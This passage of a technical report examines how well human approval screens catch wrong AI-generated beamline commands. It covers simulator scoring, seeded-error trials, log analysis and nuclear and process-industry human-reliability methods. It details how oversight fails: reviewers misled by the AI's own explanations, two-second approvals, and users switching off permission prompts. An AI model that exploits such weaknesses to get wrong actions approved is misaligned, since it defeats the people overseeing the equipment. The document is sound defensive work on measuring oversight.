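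*EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), by the team behind VISION, introduces a much better way to measure e than comparing the text of commands. It runs the AI's code and a reference answer on a simulated 11-BM beamline and compares what each does to the equipment. The simulator has the same process variables as the real beamline and uses the same Python functions. It also keeps track of motor positions, so a relative move starts where the last one ended.

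While each program runs, EnvTrace records the name, new value and time of every process variable change. It then aligns the two programs' lists, leaving gaps where one program did something the other didn't. The match rate is the number of pairs with the same variable and value, divided by the length of the aligned list. Extra and missing movements therefore both lower the match rate.

A timing score compares the pace, total duration and intervals of the matched changes. If the task involves heating, a temperature score compares the two temperature curves and their final values, and falls quickly as the difference grows. The full score combines them:

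without heating: 0.8 × match rate + 0.2 × timing score

with heating: 0.6 × match rate + 0.2 × timing score + 0.2 × temperature score

In one test, the request was to move a film 5.8 millimetres along x and align it. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the movement correctly but called `sam.aligned()`, which doesn't exist, instead of `sam.align()`. Half the operations matched and the timing was perfect, so the score was 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

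EnvTrace also has a strict pass-or-fail measure. To pass, a program must make the same changes as the reference in the same order, with numbers within 0.001 of the reference values and a total duration within 25 percent. If it heats the sample, the average and final temperature differences must both be 5 degrees or less.

#### Results for models and scientists

Van der Vleuten and colleagues tested 31 models on 116 simple requests and 20 complex ones with loops or conditions. They also asked two beamline scientists to write code for the complex requests and used the simulator to debug it before scoring. The table shows selected results.

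| | Simple: full score | Simple: strict pass rate | Complex: full score | Complex: strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (with reasoning) | 98.9% | 95.7% | 90.7% | 48.3% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 98.8% | 95.7% | 90.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 98.8% | 96.0% | 88.6% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder (480 billion parameters) | 97.8% | 96.3% | 81.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.6% | 31.9% | 42.7% | 5.0% |
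| Beamline scientist 1 | – | – | 93.5% | 55.0% |
| Beamline scientist 2 | – | – | 84.6% | 40.0% |

The best models did about as well as the scientists on complex requests and took seconds or a couple of minutes. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

Qwen2.5-Coder, which VISION originally used to write its commands, did so badly mainly because its prompt in this test was long, at about 5,000 words. With a 2,000-word prompt covering fewer functions, the same model scored 98.5 percent on the simple requests. A beamline that keeps adding functions to its assistant's prompt could therefore raise e without changing the model, and should repeat the test after each large addition.

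#### Why neither score is the error rate

Using 1 minus the strict pass rate as e in the formula would be a mistake. Some programs failed because they switched on a heating stage that was already on, which is harmless. Others left the sample at the end of a scan, while the reference answer returned it to the start, and the request didn't specify either position. The simulator's timing also varies slightly, and when the researchers compared the reference answers for simple requests with themselves, only 89.4 percent passed the strict test. A difference of two or three points between the best models is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

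The full score has the opposite weakness: a dangerous program can score well. If a program heats a film 100 degrees too hot but otherwise matches the reference, it loses only the temperature part and scores about 80 percent. The researchers' rough guide describes programs that score from 70 to 90 percent as often largely correct, with minor flaws. The strict test would fail this program.

The starting position can also determine whether a program does what was asked. One request was for a map from 0 to 0.3 millimetres in x and 0 to 0.6 in y. GPT-5 wrote an efficient zigzag, which scored only 65 percent because it visited the points in a different order from the reference. The researchers count the code as correct, but it contains only relative moves and never goes to zero first. It mapped the right area because the sample happened to start at zero in the simulation. If the previous user had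 left the sample at 2 millimetres, the scan would have mapped a different part of the film. Running each program from several starting positions would reveal this kind of error.

The simulator doesn't produce detector images or model exactly how a stage heats up. It can show that the detector took twelve exposures, but not whether the beam hit the sample or the data were any good. To get a usable e, someone who knows the beamline still has to go through the mismatches and decide which would have spoiled the experiment.

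Evaluators should also judge the action itself, even when the AI has understood the question. *Spatial Action Review* (2026) examines a model that answered questions about 541 regions of electron-microscope images and marked a point in each for other software to use. Of the points that came with a correct answer, 54.4 percent failed a check of whether they were reliable enough to use. Similarly, an assistant that scores well on interpreting instructions may do much worse on producing commands.

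### A trial with seeded errors

Measuring h requires showing people actions that the experimenter knows are wrong. Waiting for natural errors would take too long, and nobody would know about the ones that everyone missed. For *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds* (2020), Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly made radiotherapy plans with deliberate errors and inserted them at random into meetings where physicians review one another's plans. The physicians missed 45 percent of the errors, according to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*.

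A beamline could do much the same. The seeded errors should cover each type that matters, and each must pass the automatic checks before a reviewer sees it. These examples are hypothetical:

| Request | Proposal on the screen | What the reviewer has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt by 10 degrees, from 5 | Tilt to 10 degrees | The sample should end at 15 |
| Heat to 215 degrees | Heat to 250 degrees | The speech model misheard the number |
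| Heat to 250 degrees at 2 degrees per minute | Heat to 250 degrees | The heating rate is missing |
| Measure for 5 seconds | `sam.snap(5)` | The command saves no data |
| Move to a fresh spot and measure | Measure, move, measure | The first exposure is unnecessary |
| Measure sample B4 | Measure sample B4 | The camera image shows an empty holder |

Real accidents and near misses are a good source of more errors to seed. *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review*, from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, takes its embedded errors from a formal risk assessment. Developers of the checks shouldn't see all the seeded errors in advance, or they may tune the system to catch exactly those.

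No seeded action may reach the equipment. The trial can run on a digital twin, or the software can intercept the approval in a live session, tell the user it was a test, and show the correct proposal. Participants should agree beforehand to occasional tests, but they should not know when the tests will come or what the errors will be.

#### People and workload

The participants should be people who will use the system, with visitors and beamline staff counted separately. The workload should also be realistic, and replaying the requests from a real session is a simple way to get long runs of correct proposals with only the occasional error. Hossain and colleagues made half of their proposals forbidden, which is efficient for comparing screens but probably keeps people unusually alert.

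The trial has to count how often people approve or reject instructions. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, a radiation therapist pointed out every error aloud and clearly understood the risks, but was distracted and approved all the scans. An interviewer would have concluded that the therapist caught every error.

#### False rejections and time

A reviewer who rejects every proposal has an h of 100 percent but is useless. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that came close to this. Five physicists reviewed 20 AI-generated radiotherapy plans, five of which contained a wrong dose, a wrong margin or both. The margin is the border around the tumour that allows for movement and other uncertainties.

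The physicists caught about 80 percent of the wrong doses and never rejected a correct one. Two didn't check margins and missed every margin error. The other three found all the wrong margins but also flagged 37, 69 and 87 percent of the correct ones. Measuring a three-dimensional border by hand is difficult, and recreating it in different software gives slightly different results.

An average would hide these differences between individuals. The group caught 60 percent of the wrong margins, which sounds similar to the result for doses, but no individual's rate was close to that. Putting "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the plan's labels didn't help, though many designers would probably have added the label and assumed that it worked. Adding a reference outline later didn't help either.

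A laboratory comparing two screens therefore has to weigh the wrong actions each one stops against the correct actions it rejects. Suppose screen A stops 50 percent of wrong actions and rejects 2 percent of correct ones, while screen B stops 70 percent and rejects 15 percent. In the earlier example, with six wrong and 480 correct actions, screen B would stop 1.2 more wrong actions and reject about 62 more correct ones. If each needless rejection wastes two minutes, screen B saves time only when a wrong action wastes more than about 104 minutes. Screen B would be worth using for heating a unique sample but not for moving a stage.

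The software should also record the time per decision, because a screen that takes a minute to read may work in a trial with ten decisions but fail in a night with 200. When two layouts are compared, both should show the same facts, as Hossain and colleagues' last two screens did. Otherwise, any difference in results could come from either the layout or the extra information.

People's patience also matters. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, the first version of the checklist helped physicists find more errors in automatically generated plans, but they were overwhelmingly dissatisfied with its length. A much shorter version improved detection by a similar amount.

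#### How many errors to show

A small test can make a confirmation step look more reliable than it is. If a reviewer misses 10 percent of wrong actions, the chance of catching 30 in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. A perfect score in 30 trials is therefore reasonable evidence that the miss rate is below about 10 percent, but it can't show that the rate is as low as 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a miss, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a miss rate above 3 percent therefore takes about 100 trials without a miss, and ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300.

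If reviewers catch 15 of 30 errors, the true h could be anywhere from about 33 to 67 percent. Comparing two screens takes more data. A laboratory would need to show reviewers about 93 wrong actions on each screen to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement in h from 50 to 70 percent. Hossain and colleagues had 120 per screen, and their estimate of the difference between the last two screens still ranged from 20 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more.

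These calculations assume that every decision is independent, which is optimistic when one person makes many of them. Showing ten more wrong margins to a physicist who never checks margins would add ten misses but no new information. Recruiting more people is usually better than showing each person more errors.

A realistic error rate makes the trial much longer. If one action in 81 is wrong, showing 93 wrong actions takes more than 7,500 approvals per screen, or about 63 hours of reviewing at half a minute each. Seeding errors into one action in 20 cuts this to about 16 hours, although the measured h will probably be somewhat too high. A facility with many users could instead seed a few errors into each visit and collect results over a year.

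A small laboratory can't do any of this, but it can still find a serious problem with a short trial. If eight of ten users approve the wrong heating command, the laboratory doesn't need a larger sample to know that the screen is inadequate.

### What laboratory papers have measured

No published laboratory system appears to have been tested in a trial of this kind with its intended users. Developers have measured other things, some of which give useful values for e or a.

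| System | What its developers measured | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| VISION | Accuracy of speech recognition, routing and code | e |
| EnvTrace | Behaviour of generated code on a simulated beamline | e |
| HANBIT, at the Korea Light Source | Choice of functions, and two scientists' judgement of the results | e |
| RABIT, at the Hein Lab | Detection of 16 deliberate bugs | a |
| Safety filter at Duke University | Response to 1,932 scripts, many written to defeat it | a |
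| Osprey at Beamline 5.3.1 | Time to prepare an experiment | None |
| ORGANA, a robotic chemistry assistant | Users' frustration, physical demand and time | None |

The value of e can depend heavily on who judges the output. HANBIT's automated test implies nine wrong responses per 500 requests, while the two scientists' judgements imply about 164. The scientists' figure is the better starting point for a confirmation step because it counts valid commands that would produce the wrong experiment as errors.

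For a, one example is *LabCompiler* (2026), which tested software on errors in written laboratory procedures. The software classified the errors correctly 66.9 percent of the time, two percentage points better than the best general-purpose model without the added software. This figure can't be used directly in the formula because it measures correct classification, and a check that rejects a dangerous step for the wrong reason still protects the sample.

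*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* reports that, in a user study by ORGANA's developers, the system cut frustration and physical demand by more than half and saved users an average of 80.3 percent of their time. These are good reasons to want such an assistant, but none of them measures h.

VISION's developers have since added the EnvTrace simulator to its interface. Users can simulate the code before running it on the instrument, starting from the instrument's most recent recorded state, and see which process variables would change. They can also ask another AI model to comment on the result. A sensible next experiment would compare this screen with the original code box, using the same seeded errors in both.

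Some developers plan to collect better evidence. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose testing with deliberately introduced faults and keeping a record that separates wrong AI proposals, actions blocked by safety checks and equipment failures. They also want evaluations to report every human intervention. They haven't yet tested the safety part of their design on hardware. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, from a Toronto group, similarly lists a single log of the agent's choices and people's interventions as future work.

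### What logs can tell

Logs cost much less than a trial, and many systems already keep them. Du and colleagues recommend recording every tool call with its arguments and result in a searchable form. A log used to evaluate a confirmation step must also record the exact screen the user saw, how long it was open, and whether the user approved, edited or rejected the proposal.

Edits and rejections show which errors people catch. If users keep changing `sam.xabs` to `sam.xr`, the prompt probably explains relative moves badly. Some edits reflect a change of mind, though, and others introduce new mistakes. Van der Vleuten and colleagues note that people often make typing errors in code during stressful beamtime, so edited code should go through the automatic checks again.

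Logs don't record mistakes that nobody noticed. Suppose users at two beamlines each correct three of 500 proposals and approve the rest, so their logs look the same. If the AI made three mistakes at the first beamline and 20 at the second, then h, the share of wrong proposals that users catch, is 100 percent at the first and 15 percent at the second.

An expert can look for missed errors by comparing a sample of approved actions with the original requests. But if only three of about 480 approved actions are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain fewer than one of them on average. It makes more sense to check every approved heating command and long exposure, and only a small sample of the harmless actions.

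Some missed errors also show up in what the user does next. If someone approves `sam.xr(1.5)` and then moves the sample by −3 millimetres a few seconds later, they probably meant to move it by −1.5. The hospital trial that counted quickly cancelled orders used the same idea. Someone still has to check a sample of these reversals by hand, because the scientist may have decided to look at the other side of the film.

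Logs are especially useful for measuring how often people skip the confirmation step. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. If h is 50 percent in a laboratory's trial, but such a setting keeps a quarter of wrong actions from reaching a reviewer, the real figure is 37.5 percent.

Nobody can check a twelve-step plan in two seconds, so a log full of two-second approvals is strong evidence that people aren't reading. Long approval times don't show that people are reading, because a scientist who takes two minutes may have checked every number or may have been doing something else.

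## How industrial safety practice rates a human check

Engineers in the chemical and nuclear power industries estimate how likely a person is to miss a fault, and they have rules for when a human check counts as a safeguard at all. A laboratory that relies on someone to approve an AI's commands can use the same rules to judge how much protection that approval provides.

### Layers of protection

Many process plants use a method called layers of protection analysis. Engineers estimate how often a fault arises, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it:

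accident frequency = fault frequency × P₁ × P₂ × …

Suppose the level sensor on a tank sticks about once every ten years, so the pump keeps filling the tank. An operator who hears a high-level alarm fails to stop the pump 10 percent of the time, and a separate automatic valve fails 1 percent of the time. The tank then overflows about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once every 10,000 years.

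The earlier formula for a laboratory's remaining errors works the same way. N × e is the number of faults, while 1 − a and 1 − h are the probabilities that the automatic checks and the reviewer fail.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the alarm takes its reading from the stuck sensor, it never sounds, so the operator's factor rises from 0.1 to 1. The tank then overflows once in 1,000 years, although the operator is as capable as before. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, describes meetings in which engineers decide which of a plant's safeguards are independent layers and whether the plant needs more. A safeguard that isn't independent can stay in place, but it isn't counted in the calculation.

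IEC 61511 is the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants. Its third part (IEC, 2016) includes layers of protection analysis alongside other methods in a guidance annex, so the standard doesn't require plants to use it.

### When an operator earns credit

The usual failure probability for an operator responding to an alarm is 0.1. The Petro Solutions' trade article *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* allows this figure only if the alarm shares no sensors, network links or other hardware with the cause of the fault. Plants also normally expect a clear signal, enough time to act, and an operator trained in the response.

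Industrial safety practice gives a human check modest credit. Engineers rate automatic safety systems on four levels, and even the lowest requires a failure probability between 0.1 and 0.01. IEC 61511 limits the credit for an ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk, so engineers can't assign an alarm that runs on such a system a failure probability below 0.1, however good the operator is.

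The figure has to cover the equipment as well as the person. If the alarm fails 2 percent of the time and the operator misses 10 percent of the alarms that sound, the layer fails 11.8 percent of the time (1 − 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.118). Kosmowski (2009) similarly treats some safety functions as shared between automatic equipment and a human operator. A conflict warning on a laboratory's confirmation screen helps only if the software detects the conflict and the user acts on the warning.

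For some jobs, 0.1 is too optimistic. Process Improvement Institute (2011) lists features that make a task more complex, including similar-looking switches or valves, other work at the same time, and any judgement or calculation. Most steps in a chemical plant are simple, but operators responding to a fault are almost always doing other tasks too. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* also examines how nuisance alarms and alarm floods affect an operator's dependability. A visitor checking a loop over several similar motors while watching a detector would probably not qualify for 0.1.

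### Checkers in nuclear power stations

Nuclear engineers have more detailed figures for one person checking another. The best-known source is Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, published in 1983. It presents a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which gives estimated probabilities for human errors so that analysts can include people in a plant's risk assessment. These are its main estimates for checkers:

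| Kind of check | Chance of missing another person's error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with written instructions | 0.1 |
| Routine check without written instructions | 0.2 |
| Special one-off check, with something to alert the checker | 0.05 |
| Check that requires active work, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 |
| Check by the second member of a two-person team during a routine task | 0.5 |

The handbook attaches an uncertainty factor of five to these estimates, so an estimate of 0.1 could mean anything from 0.02 to 0.5. It also gives no credit for more than two checkers, so an analyst can't keep lowering the calculated risk by adding signatures.

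The 1 percent miss rate for active checks supports asking users to enter a critical value themselves, but the hospital trial of this method found a much smaller benefit than that rate would suggest.

### Dependence between the checker and the checked

Two people can make the same mistake for related reasons. In a 1980 draft of the handbook, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) devoted a chapter to this problem and distinguished direct from indirect dependence. In direct dependence, the first person's action influences the second person, as when a nurse hears a colleague's answer before checking the dose. In indirect dependence, something else, such as a wrong label, misleads both people.

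An AI and its reviewer can have both kinds of dependence. Direct dependence can arise when the AI's confident explanation persuades the reviewer that a wrong command is right. Indirect dependence can arise if VISION's manual describes `sam.thabs(10)` as a tilt by 10 degrees, because that description can mislead both the model and a user who looks up the command.

THERP adjusts the checker's chance of failure with this formula:

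P′ = P + d × (1 − P)

P is the chance that an independent checker misses the error, and P′ is that chance after allowing for dependence. The value of d is 0 for no dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete dependence.

#### A heating command explained by the AI that wrote it

Suppose 20 wrong heating commands get past a laboratory's automatic checks in a year, and an independent reviewer would miss 10 percent of them. In one case, the user asked for 215 degrees but the speech model transcribed it as 250. The table shows how the protection from the reviewer decreases. The examples and the levels assigned to them are hypothetical, since THERP doesn't cover AI.

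| Dependence | How the reviewer checks | Share missed | Wrong commands that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Writes down the intended temperature before seeing the proposal | 10% | 2 |
| Low | Sees the proposal, then compares it with the sample's data sheet | 14.5% | About 3 |
| Moderate | Compares the proposal with the original request from memory | 22.9% | About 5 |
| High | Reads mainly the AI's explanation of why 250 degrees is suitable | 55% | 11 |
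| Complete | Sees only "Heat the sample as requested" | 100% | 20 |

An independent reviewer reduces the number of ruined samples by 90%. A highly dependent reviewer prevents fewer than half of the losses, and a completely dependent one prevents none, even if they are just as careful.

These levels are rough. The THERP handbook assumed the values of d without supporting data and recommended updating them later. NRC has since collected operating records, simulator results and experimental data on human error for a newer method, IDHEAS-G. However, there is good evidence that the effect is real, including the earlier study of nurses who already knew a colleague's answer.

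SPAR-H, a simpler method for nuclear plants, also estimates how much a bad display raises the chance of error. It starts with a 0.01 chance that an operator misdiagnoses a situation, and multiplies this by 10 if the display is poor or by 50, to 0.5, if it is missing or misleading. An explanation that says "move by 1.5 millimetres" above code that moves the sample to position 1.5 is misleading. The factor of 50 is for control rooms and may not hold for beamlines, but it suggests that a false explanation can cancel most of the benefit of having a reviewer.

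SPAR-H also has a rule for rating the dependence between two actions. It assigns complete dependence if the same crew performs both actions close together in time and in the same place. It assigns moderate dependence if a different crew performs the second action soon after the first, even if that crew has additional information. If the AI counts as a separate crew, a beamline user's approval a few seconds after the AI's proposal appears would therefore be rated as moderately dependent at best.

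#### Errors that are hard for everyone

The AI's and the reviewer's errors can remain dependent even if the reviewer never sees the AI's explanation, because both may struggle with the same difficult requests.

Suppose half of a laboratory's requests are simple and half are complicated. The AI misinterprets 1 percent of the simple requests and 7 percent of the complicated ones, an average of 4 percent. The reviewer misses 5 percent of the errors in simple requests and 45 percent of those in complicated ones, an average of 25 percent.

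The share of all actions that will be wrong and still run is the average of 0.01 × 0.05 and 0.07 × 0.45, which is 1.6 percent, or eight errors in 500 actions. Multiplying the averages (0.04 × 0.25) gives only 1 percent, or five errors.

Popov and Strigini argue that an engineer cannot tell how reliable software and its checker will be together just from knowing how reliable each one is. They also point out the limits of measuring a checker by deliberately introducing faults. A seeded-error trial should therefore include mistakes that the laboratory's own AI has made, in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

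Dependence can work in the other direction, as when a person notices an empty sample holder that the AI can't see. The reviewer is most valuable when they are good at catching the errors the AI is likely to make.

### Confirming an action in a control room

Much of the advice in the NRC's 2020 *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* concerns operators who control pumps and valves through software. The guidelines are criteria for reviewing a design, not legal requirements, and they are cautious about confirmation steps.

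The NRC warns that these confirmation steps are often "ill timed", because they appear just after the user has chosen an action and is still happy with the choice. Someone who selects the wrong file to delete will probably think about whether they want to delete something, not which file they selected. The confirmation should therefore draw attention to the goal of the action. For a beamline, "Heat sample B4 to 250 degrees, above its melting point?" would be better than "Run heating command?"

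When an AI interprets a request, the user may be seeing the proposed command for the first time at the confirmation screen, so they have less reason to feel committed to it than to their own request. This helps them catch the AI's mistakes more than their own. If the user asked for sample B4 but meant B5, a screen that repeats "B4" appears just after they have committed to that choice, as with the file deletion.

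Several other recommendations apply directly to laboratory software:

- Put reference values beside a number, such as the current value, the normal range and the alarm limits. A user who sees 250 next to a melting point of 230 doesn't have to remember the melting point.
- Send complex or safety-critical inputs to a holding file for review, then use a separate command to transfer them to the control system. A queue that doesn't start automatically can do this at a beamline.
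- Make verification a separate action, because people can learn to press the confirming key without thinking.
- Never start a blocked action automatically when the condition that blocked it clears. If an open door stops a robot arm, closing the door shouldn't set the arm moving.
- Slow the response to an input where this does no harm, so that the operator has time to notice a mistake. At a beamline, slower heating could change the result, so this won't suit every sample.

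The NRC also advises against automatically correcting commands that control the plant, because the software may replace a correct entry with a wrong one. HANBIT, the Korean beamline software, makes some such corrections. Under the NRC's advice, it would instead warn the user and ask for confirmation. In the manganese example at Beamline 5.3.1, the system follows this approach by proposing a corrected energy for the user to approve.

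In another version of its guidance, the NRC calls for confirmation before extensive changes, particularly those that are hard to reverse, rather than before every action. It wants the messages to be "simple, positive, and direct".

### Testing the control room with its operators

A design can follow all this advice and still fail in use. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) describes how a plant should test its complete control room, including the equipment, procedures and people.

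The test takes place on a simulator that closely reproduces the real room, including the lighting, the noise and the delay before readings appear. The simulator also includes controls that the operators won't need, because nearby displays can affect how people use the controls they do need. A beamline test that shows one confirmation screen on a quiet office computer leaves out most of these conditions.

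The testers must not have helped to design the control room. The participants should be the kind of operators who will work there, with a realistic mix of experience, and shouldn't include engineers from the design team or crews chosen for being unusually good. Participants receive normal training until their performance is stable, but no practice on the test scenarios. The plant also runs a pilot with different participants to find problems in the test.

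Before testing, the plant decides which measurements determine whether the design passes. It also collects diagnostic measurements, such as workload and how well operators understand the state of the plant, to help explain any failures. People who did not do the analysis recheck it. The plant must resolve every failure on a pass-or-fail measurement before it accepts the design.

One aim is to check the plant risk assessment's assumptions about people. If a laboratory calculates its risk on the assumption that users miss 10 percent of wrong heating commands, it should test that figure. Testing a few crews in a simulator can reveal a serious flaw but can't establish a precise failure rate.

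The NRC also wants plants to record the limitations of each test, such as the absence of conflicts between productivity and safety. This limitation is a particular problem for laboratories. Test participants have no reason to hurry if nobody loses beamtime when they reject a command, while a real visitor may have only two hours of beamtime left.

### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

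In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It gives non-binding advice on using AI with equipment that controls physical processes, and is for organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as water treatment plants.

The agencies say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. A model can give operators plausible but false information, which they may then act on. According to the guidance, organisations normally use language models in their business systems, perhaps on data exported from the plant. AI laboratory assistants work much closer to the equipment, because they write commands for motors and heaters.

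The guidance recommends limiting how much AI controls equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. It presents human oversight as a way to catch errors, but also warns that people may rely too heavily on the AI and lose the skills to work without it.

To address dependence on AI, CISA and its partners advise training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. The agencies also encourage operators to ask for explanations of the AI's decisions, but say it is an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial equipment. A laboratory would probably get a better check from a second thermometer than from a longer explanation by the AI.

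The agencies recommend testing the AI in stages, first on equipment built for testing, then on a more realistic setup that may include real hardware, and only then in production. The guidance supports human oversight on the basis of reasonable engineering judgement rather than a measured benefit. It reports no trial of operators approving or rejecting an AI's proposals, so it gives no probability that this step will fail.

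### Whether approval counts as an independent layer

The best reason to give approval some credit is that only the user knows what they meant, so they may be the only safeguard that can detect a misheard temperature within the allowed range. The user can also look at the sample. Unlike an operator responding to an alarm, they usually don't have to act within minutes to prevent damage.

The objection is that the AI being checked often supplies much of the evidence the reviewer uses. If its explanation is wrong, the reviewer is like an operator whose alarm depends on a stuck sensor. Some mistakes begin with the user, who will naturally approve a command that matches their wrong request.

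The figure of 0.1 is a poor fit for approvals. An alarm alerts a trained operator to a problem that needs a response. An approval request usually presents a correct action, and the reviewer has to notice the rare exception without an alarm. In most of the experiments described earlier, people missed well over 10 percent of the errors.

A laboratory should therefore give human approval no credit as a safeguard when the reviewer relies mainly on the same AI's explanation. It should assign the approval a failure probability of 1 when deciding whether the other protections are sufficient. The confirmation step should stay because it may still save samples, but the laboratory shouldn't remove a temperature limit on the assumption that somebody will read the screen.

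Approval can earn credit if the evidence comes from a source other than the AI. The user could enter the intended temperature before seeing the proposal, ordinary software could derive the interpretation from the code, and a separate sensor or camera could show the state of the sample. The laboratory would then measure how often its own users miss realistic errors and use that rate as the credit instead of 0.1, so a 30 percent miss rate would give a credit of 0.3.

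With 20 wrong heating commands a year, even that reviewer would let six through. If the polymer film melts at 230 degrees, staff could set a limit of 225 in the heater's controller during the experiment. The limit would block the misheard command to heat to 250, however convincing the AI's explanation was. The reviewer would still need to look for mistakes at temperatures the film can withstand.
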